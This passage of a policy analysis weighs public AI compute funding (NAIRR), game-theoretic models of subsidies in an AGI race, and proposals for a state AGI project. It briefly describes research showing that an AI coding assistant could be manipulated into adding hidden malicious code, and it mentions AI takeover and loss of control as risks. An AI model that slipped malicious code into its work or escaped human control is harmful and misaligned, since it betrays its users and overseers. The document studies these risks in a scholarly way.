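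NSF's two-year review of the pilot describes five projects. Two apply AI to practical tasks, one to identifying farm pests and the other to planning radiotherapy for cervical cancer. A third, KnotGym, is a simulated world in which AI systems try to tie and untie knots. It measures how well they reason about physical objects, and developers could also use it to train them to reason better about such objects.

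The other two concern safety. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette developed MalInstructCoder and used it to show that someone could manipulate an AI coding assistant into adding malicious code while its work still looked normal. This matters because companies now let AI write so much of their software. The National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University will let researchers around the country examine the internal computations of large language models. Because they can use it to make many discoveries, it may eventually matter more than any single result.

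Two out of five is a high share, but officials chose these examples to make the programme look good. MalInstructCoder is the only finished safety result among them. That is little for two years, though a short anniversary article would leave out most of what 600 teams had published by then. The record supports the claim that outsiders can do useful safety research with public machines, but not that they do a lot of it or that any company has changed a frontier model because of it.

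### Other users and trained students

If only about one project in eight concerns safety, most of the compute goes to other work. Lambert, who supports NAIRR and has used its credits, worried that too much of this kind of funding goes to applications. He thought large models for weather and the natural sciences should wait until the public understood the core technology behind the AI boom. From a safety point of view, these projects mostly waste scarce chips, though like the applied work in Genesis, they hardly speed up frontier AI.

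Research on better training methods is a more serious concern. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents such a method. Its researchers used three machines that also serve NAIRR, although they got their computing time through ACCESS.

NAIRR's small size helps the supporters' case, up to a point. Its 1,360 chips equal about 0.4% of Meta's 2024 purchase, so AI would advance hardly any faster if companies had them instead, but they add a lot to what independent safety researchers have. However, if a university group published a way to save 1% of the computing needed for training, a company training on 350,000 chips would gain the equivalent of 3,500 more, over twice NAIRR's entire stock. A few results like that could outweigh many applied projects, such as pest detectors, and perhaps a good number of safety projects too.

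NAIRR could reduce this risk without turning away applied scientists. Reviewers could give safety projects priority on the newest chips, as the 2024 call almost did, and give the lowest priority to work on making frontier models cheaper to train. Some borderline decisions would be unfair, since research on efficient models also helps poorer universities study AI, but having no priorities would be a bigger problem.

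NAIRR had also reached about 6,000 students by early 2026, and many of them will end up in industry. Officials see this as a success. One of NAIRR's stated goals is a larger AI workforce, and the deputy director of the San Diego centre told Bruch that the research leads to start-ups and products. Someone who worries about capability progress could see those start-ups and products as a warning sign.

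How much harm this does depends on what the students learn and where they would have gone otherwise. Many used the resource only in a course, and frontier developers are unlikely to hire someone because of one course. They are much more likely to hire a doctoral student who has spent three years improving the training of language models. They are also much more likely to hire a doctoral student in interpretability, but that student may well do safety research at the company. This would still help with safety, though it would leave one fewer independent critic outside the company.

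### One level below the frontier

Ellen Zegura, a senior NSF official, says the agency will be "priced out" of the most powerful computing and wants researchers to have broad access to the next level down. In FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*, she adds that researchers need to stay "in shooting distance" of the top so that a new idea can grow into something bigger. She was talking about innovation, but safety researchers have the same problem. If a dangerous ability first appears in a frontier model, people who study weaker models will find it late.

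Researchers can still learn a lot from weaker models. Many flaws are common to models of different sizes, and outsiders can examine the inner workings of a downloadable model in ways that no company allows for its best product. For example, researchers can spend years using open models to test a method for detecting hidden malicious behaviour before anyone needs it for frontier models. NAIRR is better suited to building up this kind of knowledge than to checking new products, because some warnings would come too late. An outside group could not watch how a new ability develops during a frontier model's training, and a group that applies for compute on the day of a model's release may wait three months for an answer.

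Researchers checking new products would usually benefit more from access to the companies' own models than from more computing power. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI gave Britain's AI Security Institute unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with the protections removed, and some of its internal safety guidance. A university could not recreate any of these on a public supercomputer.

Ordinary access is also cheap. One sample application in Michael and Middelkoop's guide is for $16,000 to use an OpenAI model for a year, so the company's $1 million in credits would cover about sixty such projects. That project would run a public data service. A serious search for dangerous abilities might cost more, but probably still not much compared with buying chips. Credits let researchers send a model questions and read its answers, but not examine its internal workings. Adan and colleagues consider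 this too little access to check many of the properties that matter for safety.

Companies also set the terms of access to their models. Researchers who probe a model can lose their accounts or face legal threats, and a company can give a government institute broad access while refusing a professor who criticizes it. The access provisions in the CREATE AI Act could help if they gave researchers a stable way to use closed models, especially if companies could not withdraw access after an embarrassing result.

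The Center for AI Policy, which had called the Senate roadmap a road to nowhere, supported both NAIRR and the CREATE AI Act in April 2025. It argued that companies have the resources to explain how their models reach decisions but prefer to work on "shiny products", while academics have better incentives but too few chips. It wanted permanent, full funding for NAIRR and asked the Trump administration to prioritize explainability research. So one of the groups most worried about catastrophic AI backed computing power for all kinds of AI research. It also expected better explainability to make AI systems more capable, and counted this as a benefit.

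## Two economic models of what a subsidy does to safety

Governments can lower costs for frontier developers as well as for academics, by subsidising chips and data centres or by funding research that anyone can use. Unlike most academics who use public computing power, frontier developers are racing to build AGI. A developer could spend the savings on safety, speed or both, and its choice will depend partly on what it expects its rivals to do. Economists study such choices with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide.

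In two recent models, giving developers more resources can raise or lower the risk of disaster. The direction depends mostly on how much harder safety becomes as systems improve in the first model, while in the second it depends on how many developers are in the race.

### A contest with a safety tax

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers that each buy compute and divide it between performance, which helps them win, and safety. The first equation covers performance:

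p = B · Xp^β

Here *p* is the performance of the developer's system and *Xp* is the compute the developer uses to improve performance. *B* is how productive that compute is, and β (beta) is how quickly performance grows as the developer adds compute. If β is 0.5, four times the compute gives twice the performance.

The second equation covers safety:

s = A · Xs^α · p^(−θ)

Safety, *s*, is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster. Odds of 4 mean four to one, or an 80% chance of no disaster. *Xs* is the compute used for safety, *A* is how productive that compute is, and α (alpha) is how quickly safety grows with it. θ (theta) is how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds unless the developer uses more compute for safety.

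Jensen and colleagues use θ to represent the safety tax, a term they take from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. It is the extra money or time, or the loss of performance, required to build a safe system instead of an unsafe one. The tax could be small for driverless cars, since few people would buy one that drives fast and crashes. It could be large for a model whose growing knowledge of biology gives criminals more to misuse. It could even be negative if better performance made a system safer. When θ is zero, safety still takes compute, but the amount does not rise with performance.

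A developer's chance of winning, *q*, is its share of everyone's performance added together, so a developer with twice the performance of its only rival wins two times in three. The winner gets a prize worth 1. After a disaster nobody gets the prize, and every developer loses an amount *d*. If σ (sigma) is the overall chance of no disaster and *r* is the price of compute, a developer's expected payoff is:

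σq − (1 − σ)d − r(Xs + Xp)

In the main version, each developer can cause a disaster independently, so if two developers each have an 80% chance of avoiding one, the chance that both do is 64%. In the other version, only the winner can cause a disaster.

Jensen and colleagues looked for Nash equilibria, in which no developer could do better by changing its own spending while the others kept theirs. They found these by computer because the equations have no simple solution. They accepted a claim if it held at every combination of values they tested, so the results are patterns across many examples, and an untested combination could contradict one.

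### Cheaper compute for everyone

When all developers are identical, cheaper compute lowers safety if and only if θ is greater than α/β. If safety and performance respond equally well to compute (α = β), the threshold is 1.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer with safety odds of 4, or an 80% chance of no disaster, doubles both kinds of compute. This multiplies its odds by 2^(0.5 − 0.5θ). If θ is 1.5, the odds fall to 3.36, or 77%. If θ is 0.5, they rise to 4.76, or 83%.

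This example illustrates returns to scale, meaning what happens to safety when a developer buys more of everything in the same proportions. A developer facing a lower price would also reconsider how to divide its compute, so the example does not show the full equilibrium. The last row of the table includes that adjustment, assuming two developers, each able to cause a disaster independently, and a disaster cost of a tenth of the prize.

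| Chance that one developer avoids disaster | θ = 1.5 | θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the subsidy | 80% | 80% |
| Twice the compute, same split | 77% | 83% |
| Compute at half price, after both developers adjust | 79% | 82% |

Developers partly offset both effects. When θ is 1.5, the subsidy makes safety harder to achieve, and developers raise the safety share of their budgets from 63% to 67%. When θ is 0.5, the subsidy makes safety easier to achieve, and they cut that share from 39% to 36%. An official who judged safety only by that share would therefore be wrong in both cases.

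Unlike a price cut, university grants mostly work by producing published research that gives every developer better methods, which raises *A* for safety methods and *B* for capability methods. If *B* rises equally for everyone, no developer's chance of winning changes, but safety becomes harder whenever θ is above zero. So when θ is between zero and α/β, cheaper compute makes identical developers safer, while better capability methods make them less safe.

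Most research programmes improve both kinds of method. In this model, a programme that makes safety compute *a*% more productive and performance compute *b*% more productive improves safety, for small changes, when *a* is greater than θ × *b*. This is a version of differential progress in which the safety tax determines how much safety progress is needed to offset a given amount of performance progress. Improvements of 8% for safety and 10% for performance would leave developers safer if θ were 0.5 and less safe if it were 1.5. Comparing how many months a grant saves on each side, as in the earlier example of exposure, does not account for the safety tax.

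### Subsidies for one developer

Governments often favour particular companies, and part of the supporters' case depends on strengthening a cautious company. Jensen and colleagues therefore allow developers to pay different prices.

If one developer's compute becomes cheap enough, the chance of disaster falls towards zero. The others can hardly compete, so the subsidised developer no longer needs to cut corners and can buy a great deal of safety. But unless the safety tax is low, a growing subsidy first reduces safety and then increases it. A modest subsidy doesn't end the competition, and it lets the subsidised developer do more of everything, including the performance work that makes safety harder.

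A subsidy large enough to end the competition would be enormous in today's market. The $32 billion a year the senators wanted is about 4% of what the big American cloud companies plan to spend on capital goods in 2026. Even if a government gave all of it to one company, it would probably still be a modest subsidy in the model's sense. The result also assumes that a developer values performance only because it helps to win a fixed prize. A company that also earned more from every improvement would have reason to keep pursuing performance after its rivals had fallen behind.

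For smaller subsidies, the best recipient depends on who is ahead and on the size of the safety tax. Jensen and colleagues compared two developers, one of them twice as productive at turning compute into performance, and let the subsidised one pay half the price the other paid. When the safety tax was very large, it was safest to subsidise neither. When it was moderately large, it was safest to subsidise only the more productive developer, because a bigger lead reduced the pressure to cut corners. When it was small, a bigger lead could do harm by making the weaker developer neglect safety to keep up, so it was better to subsidise the weaker one if either developer could cause a disaster.

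The results on caution are less intuitive. A developer may be cautious because it believes that safety is hard to achieve, which the model represents as a low *A*. Jensen and colleagues found that subsidising such a developer is safer than subsidising its rival if the rival is far more complacent and only the winner can cause a disaster. If the rival is only slightly more complacent, subsidising the cautious developer can be less safe. When every developer can cause a disaster, subsidising the cautious one is not always safer, even if the difference is large.

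A developer may instead be cautious because it expects to lose more from a disaster. In many of the cases examined, subsidising its less cautious rival was safer. If the cautious developer gets the subsidy, the reckless one comes under pressure and sacrifices safety, and the cautious one may not be able to make up for that. Subsidising the reckless developer relieves that pressure, and the cautious one is less inclined to cut corners in response.

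This weakens the common argument that public money should go to whichever company seems most responsible. Even if the recipient's own conduct improves, the race as a whole may become more dangerous. An official would have to know how the rivals will respond and what kind of caution the favoured company has, and the latter is hard to judge from its public statements.

| Who gets cheaper compute | Effect on safety in the model |
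|---|---|
| All developers, if identical | Safety rises if θ is below α/β and falls if it is above |
| One developer, at almost no cost | Disaster becomes unlikely |
| One developer, at a modest discount | Safety can fall, unless the safety tax is low |
| One that thinks safety is much harder than its rival does | Safer than helping the rival, if only the winner can cause a disaster |
| One that expects to lose more from a disaster | Often less safe than helping the rival |

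The developers in this model all want to win, and they value safety because in a disaster they would lose the prize and more. Jensen and colleagues point out that the results would not apply to a developer that cared only about safety.

### More resources and the number of firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. *Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026), which summarises an earlier version, adds that luck partly determines when each firm finishes, and that the chance of catastrophe depends on how much the first to finish has favoured speed over safety. If there is a catastrophe, every firm suffers a large loss; otherwise, the winner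 takes a prize.

On balance, dividing the same total resources among more firms increases the total speed of this race and the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe. Each firm has fewer resources and less influence over who wins, which weakens its reason to hurry. But a firm's haste can cause a catastrophe only if that firm finishes first, and with many rivals it probably won't, so the expected penalty for cutting corners also shrinks. With any number of firms, the race is faster than would be best for society.

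With enough firms, each would be better off on average if nobody reached AGI, yet they all keep racing. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win. Bueno de Mesquita adds that such firms could sincerely want rules that bind the whole industry. This could be one reason OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the July letter on pacing AI while continuing to build larger models.

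A subsidy that gives every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It lowers the risk of doom when AGI arrives if there are fewer firms than the number at which the expected value of reaching AGI turns negative, and raises that risk if there are more.

A simplified race with the same ingredients shows how this can happen, although the full model may differ in its details. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and each firm loses 0.5 if doom occurs. The chance of doom equals the share of its resources that the winner put into speed, so a winner that put in 30% would bring a 30% risk. Firms discount future gains and losses by 5% a year, and a firm that put everything into speed would take 20 years on average to reach AGI alone. The critical number in this race is 4, which is 2 plus the prize divided by the loss.

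| Firms | Risk of doom on arrival | The same, with ten times the resources per firm | Average wait for AGI | The same, with ten times the resources per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30.9% | 26.8% | 32 years | 3.7 years |
| 4 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 15 years | 1.5 years |
| 8 | 35.8% | 36.7% | 7 years | 0.7 years |

With two firms, each expects to gain from AGI and loses out by waiting, so impatience pushes both towards speed. More resources shorten the wait, so impatience matters less and the firms can put a larger share of those resources into safety.

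With eight firms, each expects to lose from AGI, so each has a reason to hold back and delay it. More resources bring AGI so close that one firm's restraint hardly delays it. The firms therefore hold back less and put a slightly larger share of their resources into speed.

The table shows the risk at the moment AGI arrives, which can fall while the danger over the next few years rises. In the two-firm race, a tenfold increase in resources raises the chance of doom within ten years from 8% to 25%, because AGI becomes very likely to arrive within the decade. The ten-year risk should matter a great deal to anyone who expects governments or safety researchers to make good use of the extra years if AGI arrives later. The risk on arrival may matter more to someone who expects a permanent solution to be equally far away on either path.

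Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and new capabilities. Limiting competitors conflicts with the hope that the $32 billion target would bring more organisations into AI research. Many of these organisations would never compete to build AGI, but if public money turned several of them into frontier developers, the race would become more dangerous in the way that opponents of general funding fear.

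### A cautious public entrant

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that entry by a cautious public developer can improve welfare in some environments. According to UChicago News, a government project that put safety before speed could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage its private rivals to be more careful. Similarly, if a company convincingly commits to moving slowly, its competitors have less reason to fear being overtaken and should slow down too.

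This effect on rivals may depend on whether the public project joins them or replaces one of them. The next table uses the simplified race with two firms and their original resources. The public project is about half as fast as one of the firms, never causes doom and leaves the firms with nothing if it wins.

| Public project | Share of resources that private firms put into speed | Chance that the project arrives first | Overall risk of doom on arrival |
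|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9% | – | 30.9% |
| Joins the two firms | 31.1% | 19% | 25% |
| Replaces one of them | 29.5% | 34% | 20% |

The overall risk falls whether the safe project joins the race or replaces a private firm, mainly because the project sometimes reaches AGI first. In this race, a firm with better prospects takes fewer risks because it has more to lose. Replacing a dangerous competitor improves the remaining firm's prospects, so that firm becomes more careful. A project that joins the race usually makes the firms slightly more reckless because it reduces their chance of winning the prize. The exception is a race with eight firms, which already expect AGI to leave them worse off and become very slightly more careful when the project joins.

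The benefit depends on the state project being safe. If the project were as dangerous as its rivals, most of the benefit would disappear, and if it also added speed, it could make matters worse. The government must also keep the project cautious after it falls behind, and rivals must believe that it will. An actual government would find this hard to promise, even though it is easy to assume in a model.

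*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reaches a less favourable result. It models three companies during the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing human experts in every scientific field. If one company adopts the pace that would be best for all three together, the other two slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than it would under a common rule. The rivals' response depends on how the prize works, and under some assumptions they do not slow at all. A cautious public project is therefore a weak substitute for a limit that binds every developer.

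### How the models' assumptions differ

The two main models seem to give conflicting results for a race between two identical developers with a large safety tax. A general subsidy makes this race more dangerous in Jensen and colleagues' model, while more resources make it safer in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model if the critical number of firms is greater than two. The results differ because the models allow different things to vary.

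| | Jensen and colleagues | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What a developer chooses | How much compute to buy and how to split it | How to split limited resources |
| How it wins | Better performance than its rivals | Finishing first |
| Who can cause a disaster | Any developer, or only the winner | The first to reach AGI |
| What decides the effect of a subsidy | How fast safety and performance grow with compute | The number of firms |

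In the version that Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita presented in April 2026, risk depends on the ratio of speed to safety, so a firm that doubled both would be as dangerous as before. In the equations of Jensen and colleagues, that happens only when θ equals α/β, which is also the only case in which a price cut for identical developers changes nothing. So the first model mainly shows how a subsidy works through technology, and the second how it works through competition and time. A real subsidy would have both effects, and they could partly cancel out.

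A government would need different evidence for each condition. To check the first, engineers could in principle test whether safety work keeps up as models grow. Whether the second holds depends on the market, and that could change within a year if a company left the race or a new one caught up.

### Which numbers anyone has measured

The best evidence is on β. Many experiments have found that neural networks' performance improves with compute along a smooth curve like the one in the first equation. But those experiments mostly measure error on a test. In the contest, doubling performance doubles a company's odds of winning, and nobody knows how much lower an error rate has to be to double those odds.

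Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that α has been studied much less. They cite early results in which some measures of safety improved with compute, and work by Bai and colleagues (2022) in which helpful and harmless behaviour improved at similar rates as language models got larger. These results are mildly encouraging about the safety tax. However, a model that refuses harmful requests could still cause a catastrophe, and none of these results shows how the chance of a catastrophe changes when a company spends more on safety research.

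They give no measured value for θ. Researchers could begin to estimate it by measuring how much extra safety work models of different sizes each need to meet the same standard. This would be a good use of public compute and relevant to many decisions besides subsidies. It would not show whether the pattern continues in systems much more capable than any tested so far.

The critical number of firms is just as uncertain. In the simplified race it is 3 if a company considers doom as bad as the prize is good, and 12 if it considers doom a tenth as bad. Companies do not publish how they value their own destruction, and their executives might disagree with their shareholders about it. A government that counted three to six serious contenders could not tell whether that was above or below the critical number.

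Gan is open about this problem and describes the calibration as a scenario. Gan initially assumes that racing companies put half their compute into capability research and 5% into safety, and that running at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The 75% figure is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan also tries 25%. In the main scenario, the companies get through the dangerous period in 18 months if they race, and in 69 months at the pace that is best for them jointly.

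Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much speed could matter in a dangerous period, though its inputs are uncertain. At full speed, losing a month would raise the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 77%. Making every company use 25% of its compute for safety would lower it to 54%, and the common pace would lower it to 4%. The size of these effects depends on the assumption that safety knowledge builds up quickly, with a year's worth cutting the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds. If safety research were much less productive, slowing down would achieve much less.

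### Knowledge that spreads, new firms and rival states

Jensen and colleagues leave the spread of knowledge between developers to future work. This is a serious gap when judging research grants, since grant holders usually publish. In Gan's model, if every company published its capability findings immediately, they would all slow to the pace that is best for them jointly, because none could get ahead by hurrying and each would bear the full danger that its own research added.

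That seems to favour open, publicly funded research, but the condition is hard to meet. If only academics publish, a company can combine their findings with its own secrets and still gain a lead. Published methods also help new companies enter. Gan finds that each company races harder when there are more of them, so openness could intensify the race even if it reduces the advantage of leading.

Jensen and colleagues also leave out entry and exit. Cheaper compute would probably attract new developers, including some that could not have afforded to compete before. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' comparison of races with different numbers of firms shows why this matters. In the simplified race, giving two firms ten times the resources lowers the risk on arrival from 30.9% to 26.8%. If the same subsidy attracted six more firms, each with the same resources, the risk would be 36.7%. Limiting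 the subsidy to existing companies would avoid this, but it would also protect them from competition in every other respect.

The first model leaves out rival states, since a single authority sets everyone's price. A real government can subsidise only the developers it can reach, and another government may respond with its own money. Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita do consider races between countries, and they find an extra reason to hurry, because a country may want to stop its rival from winning even if it gains little from winning itself. A subsidy that makes American companies safer when they compete only with each other might therefore have a different effect if China matched it.

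In both models, developers also decide only once and can't adjust to what their rivals do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety improves at a steady rate in the background. If the danger is great enough, the firms can hold each other to a safe pace without any government, because each knows that if it races ahead, the other will too. Faster safety progress makes this restraint easier to sustain, so public money that speeds up safety research could both make systems safer and make restraint more attractive to companies. But racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

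Secrecy makes such restraint harder, since a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a related model in which firms can permanently stop developing. Both may continue until disaster if each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, but they always stop eventually if each learns quickly enough. This supports one way public spending could improve safety. Officials with the skills and machines to examine advanced models could give each company better evidence of what the others are doing, which a cheaper supply of chips would not.

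## Proposals for a government-run project to build AGI

In the economic models, a public AGI project makes a race safer if it prioritises caution over speed. The best-known American proposal for such a project, made in November 2024 by a commission that advises Congress on China, prioritised speed. It called for a programme like the Manhattan Project so that the United States would reach AGI before China.

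### The commission's proposal

In its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of 32 recommendations in the report, which all 12 commissioners approved. The Commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every area of thought and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second part is much more demanding than the first. A system could match most people at everything and still be worse than the best mathematicians at mathematics, so officials could have argued for years about whether the programme had succeeded.

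The commissioners asked that the government be able to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and that the Pentagon give AI supplies a "DX rating". Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, a newsletter critique from the same week, explains that this rating would put the government first in line for every chip Nvidia sells, and for data centres, AI models and electrical transformers. It would not let the government seize private property. Tong reported in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commissioners gave no specific investment strategies.

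Two of them explained their reasons in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). Michael Kuiken, who had suggested the idea, thought it critical for the United States to move first, and wanted the government to assume that China could surprise it at any time. Randall Schriver worried more about complacency than about a lack of regulation. When Axios asked about losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged "risks along the way" but said he would rather the American government had this capability than the Chinese government. He did not address whether anyone who had AGI could control it.

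Kuiken expected companies to do the work under contract, as they had for the Apollo programme and the original Manhattan Project. But the army ran the original project, while the commissioners let the executive branch decide how this one would work. That left open who could order a halt, which matters a great deal for safety.

The report also gave little support for the proposal. Hyperdimensional found no other mention of AGI or the Manhattan Project in its nearly 800 pages, despite a detailed section on AI competition with China, and suspected that some members had inserted the idea to test the public's reaction. The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence "threadbare". Some of Hyperdimensional's questions would matter even to someone who only wanted to win the race. Somebody would have to choose between the companies' different technical approaches, and many of their researchers are not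 American citizens. China can build power stations and data centres very quickly, so it might do better in a race between governments than in one between companies.

Congress does not seem to have acted on the call. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, shows only one enacted AI law as of August 2026, which covers intimate images published without consent. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump compared to the Manhattan Project, mostly applies AI to science. The commissioners have also turned to other priorities, at least in public. The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* lists a "Quantum First" goal for 2030 among their main proposals in 2025, but no AGI programme. One recommendation on AI and other advanced technologies is in a classified annex, so they may not have dropped the idea.

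### A "suicide race"

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute replied in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024), the day after the commission published its report. He argued that a system better than people at all thinking would also be better at AI research, so it could improve itself very quickly. He added that nobody knows how to predict or control such a system, or how to give it human goals. He called the race to build one a "suicide race" because the winner would lose control of its own invention. Instead, he wanted the United States to build "Tool AI" for industry, science, education, health care and defence.

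Tegmark overstated his case in places. He accused the commissioners of scientific fraud for suggesting that AGI is almost certainly controllable. Their recommendation does not mention control, which is a serious omission but not a false claim. Experts also disagree about how hard control will be. His argument still works with a weaker premise, since even a moderate chance of losing control would be a good reason not to hurry.

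The argument applies to anyone who builds AGI, including the companies that were already trying, so it does not show that a state project would be worse than leaving AGI to them. It also does not count against general AI research, because a government could spend heavily on Tool AI without trying to build AGI.

### The case against racing, on the racers' own assumptions

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) try to persuade people who care mainly about national security. They begin by accepting that AGI may come soon and that it would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate every other country, but they argue that racing to build it is still a mistake.

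They first argue that a race increases several largely independent risks. AI with the wrong goals could take over. People could use obedient AI to seize power. A country that feared falling behind could start a preventive war. Rapid change could cause one disruption after another until societies collapsed. People could also hand over more and more decisions to AI until they no longer had real control. Technical safety research directly addresses only the first risk. The others also require laws, treaties and institutional changes, and there is a limit to how fast democracies can make these.

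Racing also makes technical safety research less useful. Much of this research tests whether a model is dangerous, and a test is of little use if nobody will stop when a model fails it. A race that doubles the speed of development also halves the time researchers have to study each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then question how much a country would gain by winning a race to AGI. A small lead might bring little, because a country might need to be far ahead to dominate its rivals. Large leads are hard to keep because rivals can steal a model. They put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five can stop the best-resourced state attackers. A rival that expected to lose could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

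Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that supporters of racing often equate coming first with winning. But a government that accepted all of their arguments might still race if it believed its rival would do so anyway. They take no position on a rival that is certain to race whatever happens. They think no such rival exists, and that racing makes the other side more likely to race.

### Whether a state project provokes its rivals

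Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate their argument with payoffs that show how much depends on this claim. Higher numbers are better for the country making the choice.

| Outcome | As supporters of racing see it | After the arguments against racing |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

With the first set of numbers, racing is better whatever the rival does. With the second, racing is no better than holding back if the rival holds back, but it is still better if the rival races. A country that was unsure what its rival would do, and thought it could not influence the rival's choice, would therefore still race.

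Suppose that the rival races with probability *r* if this country races, and with probability *n* if it does not. Racing is worth 3 − 2*r* on average, and holding back is worth 3 − 3*n*. Holding back is better only if *n* is less than two thirds of *r*. If an American project made a Chinese one 90% likely, holding back would be better only if it reduced that probability to below 60%.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mean their numbers to show only how the outcomes rank, so the 60% figure is an illustration. They also say extinction could be much worse than domination by a rival. If a race between the two countries were the worst outcome, holding back would be sensible even if it had no effect on the rival.

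Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model when a rival would respond. Two countries each choose a cautious or an accelerated programme. Reaching AGI first is worth *A* and coming second is worth *B*. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the extra danger. A cautious country beats an accelerating one with probability *x*, which is less than half. Accelerating is then the better choice whatever the other country does if:

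(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.25, so the left side is 20. If the shared cost is 10, both countries accelerate regardless. An American project would not provoke China into racing, because China would have raced anyway. If the shared cost is 30, each country prefers caution as long as the other is cautious, but accelerates if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that the other will. A public announcement of a Manhattan Project for AGI could easily raise a rival's estimate above one in three.

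Whether the provocation claim is true therefore depends on how dangerous both governments think a race would be. Warnings like Tegmark's could make restraint possible if both governments believed them, but if only one did, the other would still have reason to race.

In the model, a country always does best to accelerate if its rival does, because a single racer already causes all of the shared harm. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second racer might add to the danger. In the example, a country should hold back even if its rival races, provided that joining in would increase the harm by more than 20.

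They also let the countries invest over many rounds, with a chance that AGI arrives in each. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is probably far away and caution brings large benefits in the meantime. In the case with a shared cost of 10, both countries would race if they chose only once. If they chose repeatedly and staying cautious yielded 1 more per round than racing alone, mutual caution could last only if AGI had less than about a 9% chance of arriving in each round. Someone who expects AGI within a few years would put the yearly chance well above that.

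China's actions matter more than any of these numbers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, although it might feel compelled to if the talk of a race continues. The paper finds none of the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The American government has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports.

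According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), the commissioners found in their latest report that Chinese forces are actively seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips. But the military could want better chips for drones and intelligence work without planning to build AGI.

The history of the atomic bomb gives some support to the provocation claim. The Americans raced because they feared a German bomb, but Germany's project was always far smaller. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed why, and urged Stalin to start a programme. Soviet spies then aided that programme, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. The American project was hidden from the public but not from the Soviet Union, its most important rival. The Soviet Union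 would surely have wanted a bomb after Hiroshima anyway, so the American project's secrecy probably affected the timing of the Soviet programme more than the decision to pursue a bomb.

American companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI and say openly that they want to build AGI. Chinese leaders who find this alarming have had plenty of time to react. A state project would therefore be less provocative than if AI were still a small academic field, but it would make the spending look more military. A company's model might be a product, but it is hard not to see a military purpose when a government calls its project a race and puts the Pentagon in charge of supplies.

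### What one public project could do better

The case for a public project can rest on safety alone, without the goal of beating China. A company that delays a model for safety reasons may lose customers and investors. A government laboratory has no customers, so it could spend months testing a model or decide never to release it. If a government laboratory replaced the American companies at the frontier, it would also end the race between them.

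A state could also protect models better from theft. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by RAND, an American research organisation, that without government help, companies may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing their models. Theft matters for safety because a thief gets a model's abilities but may not share its developer's caution. But governments can provide guards, intelligence and secure buildings without taking over the research.

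Supporters also hope that a single project would put safety first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would let the leader use some of that lead for extra safety work when the danger was greatest. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes the government would want to use its lead for safety and that China would not attack first. They see little sign that the current administration wants to do so. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home.

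The last objection is the most serious one against a permanent monopoly. Today a researcher who thinks a company is reckless can resign, join a competitor and tell the newspapers. In a classified project with no competitors, the same person could only resign. Supporters of public research funding want independent experts, but those experts would have very little to examine.

A government would also need a way to stop companies from training frontier models themselves. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the US government might use the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct scarce supplies to national defence, to take so much computing power that nobody else could train one. People disagree about whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts. If it failed, the companies would keep racing, and the public project would be another competitor.

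### Safety features and the lead they need

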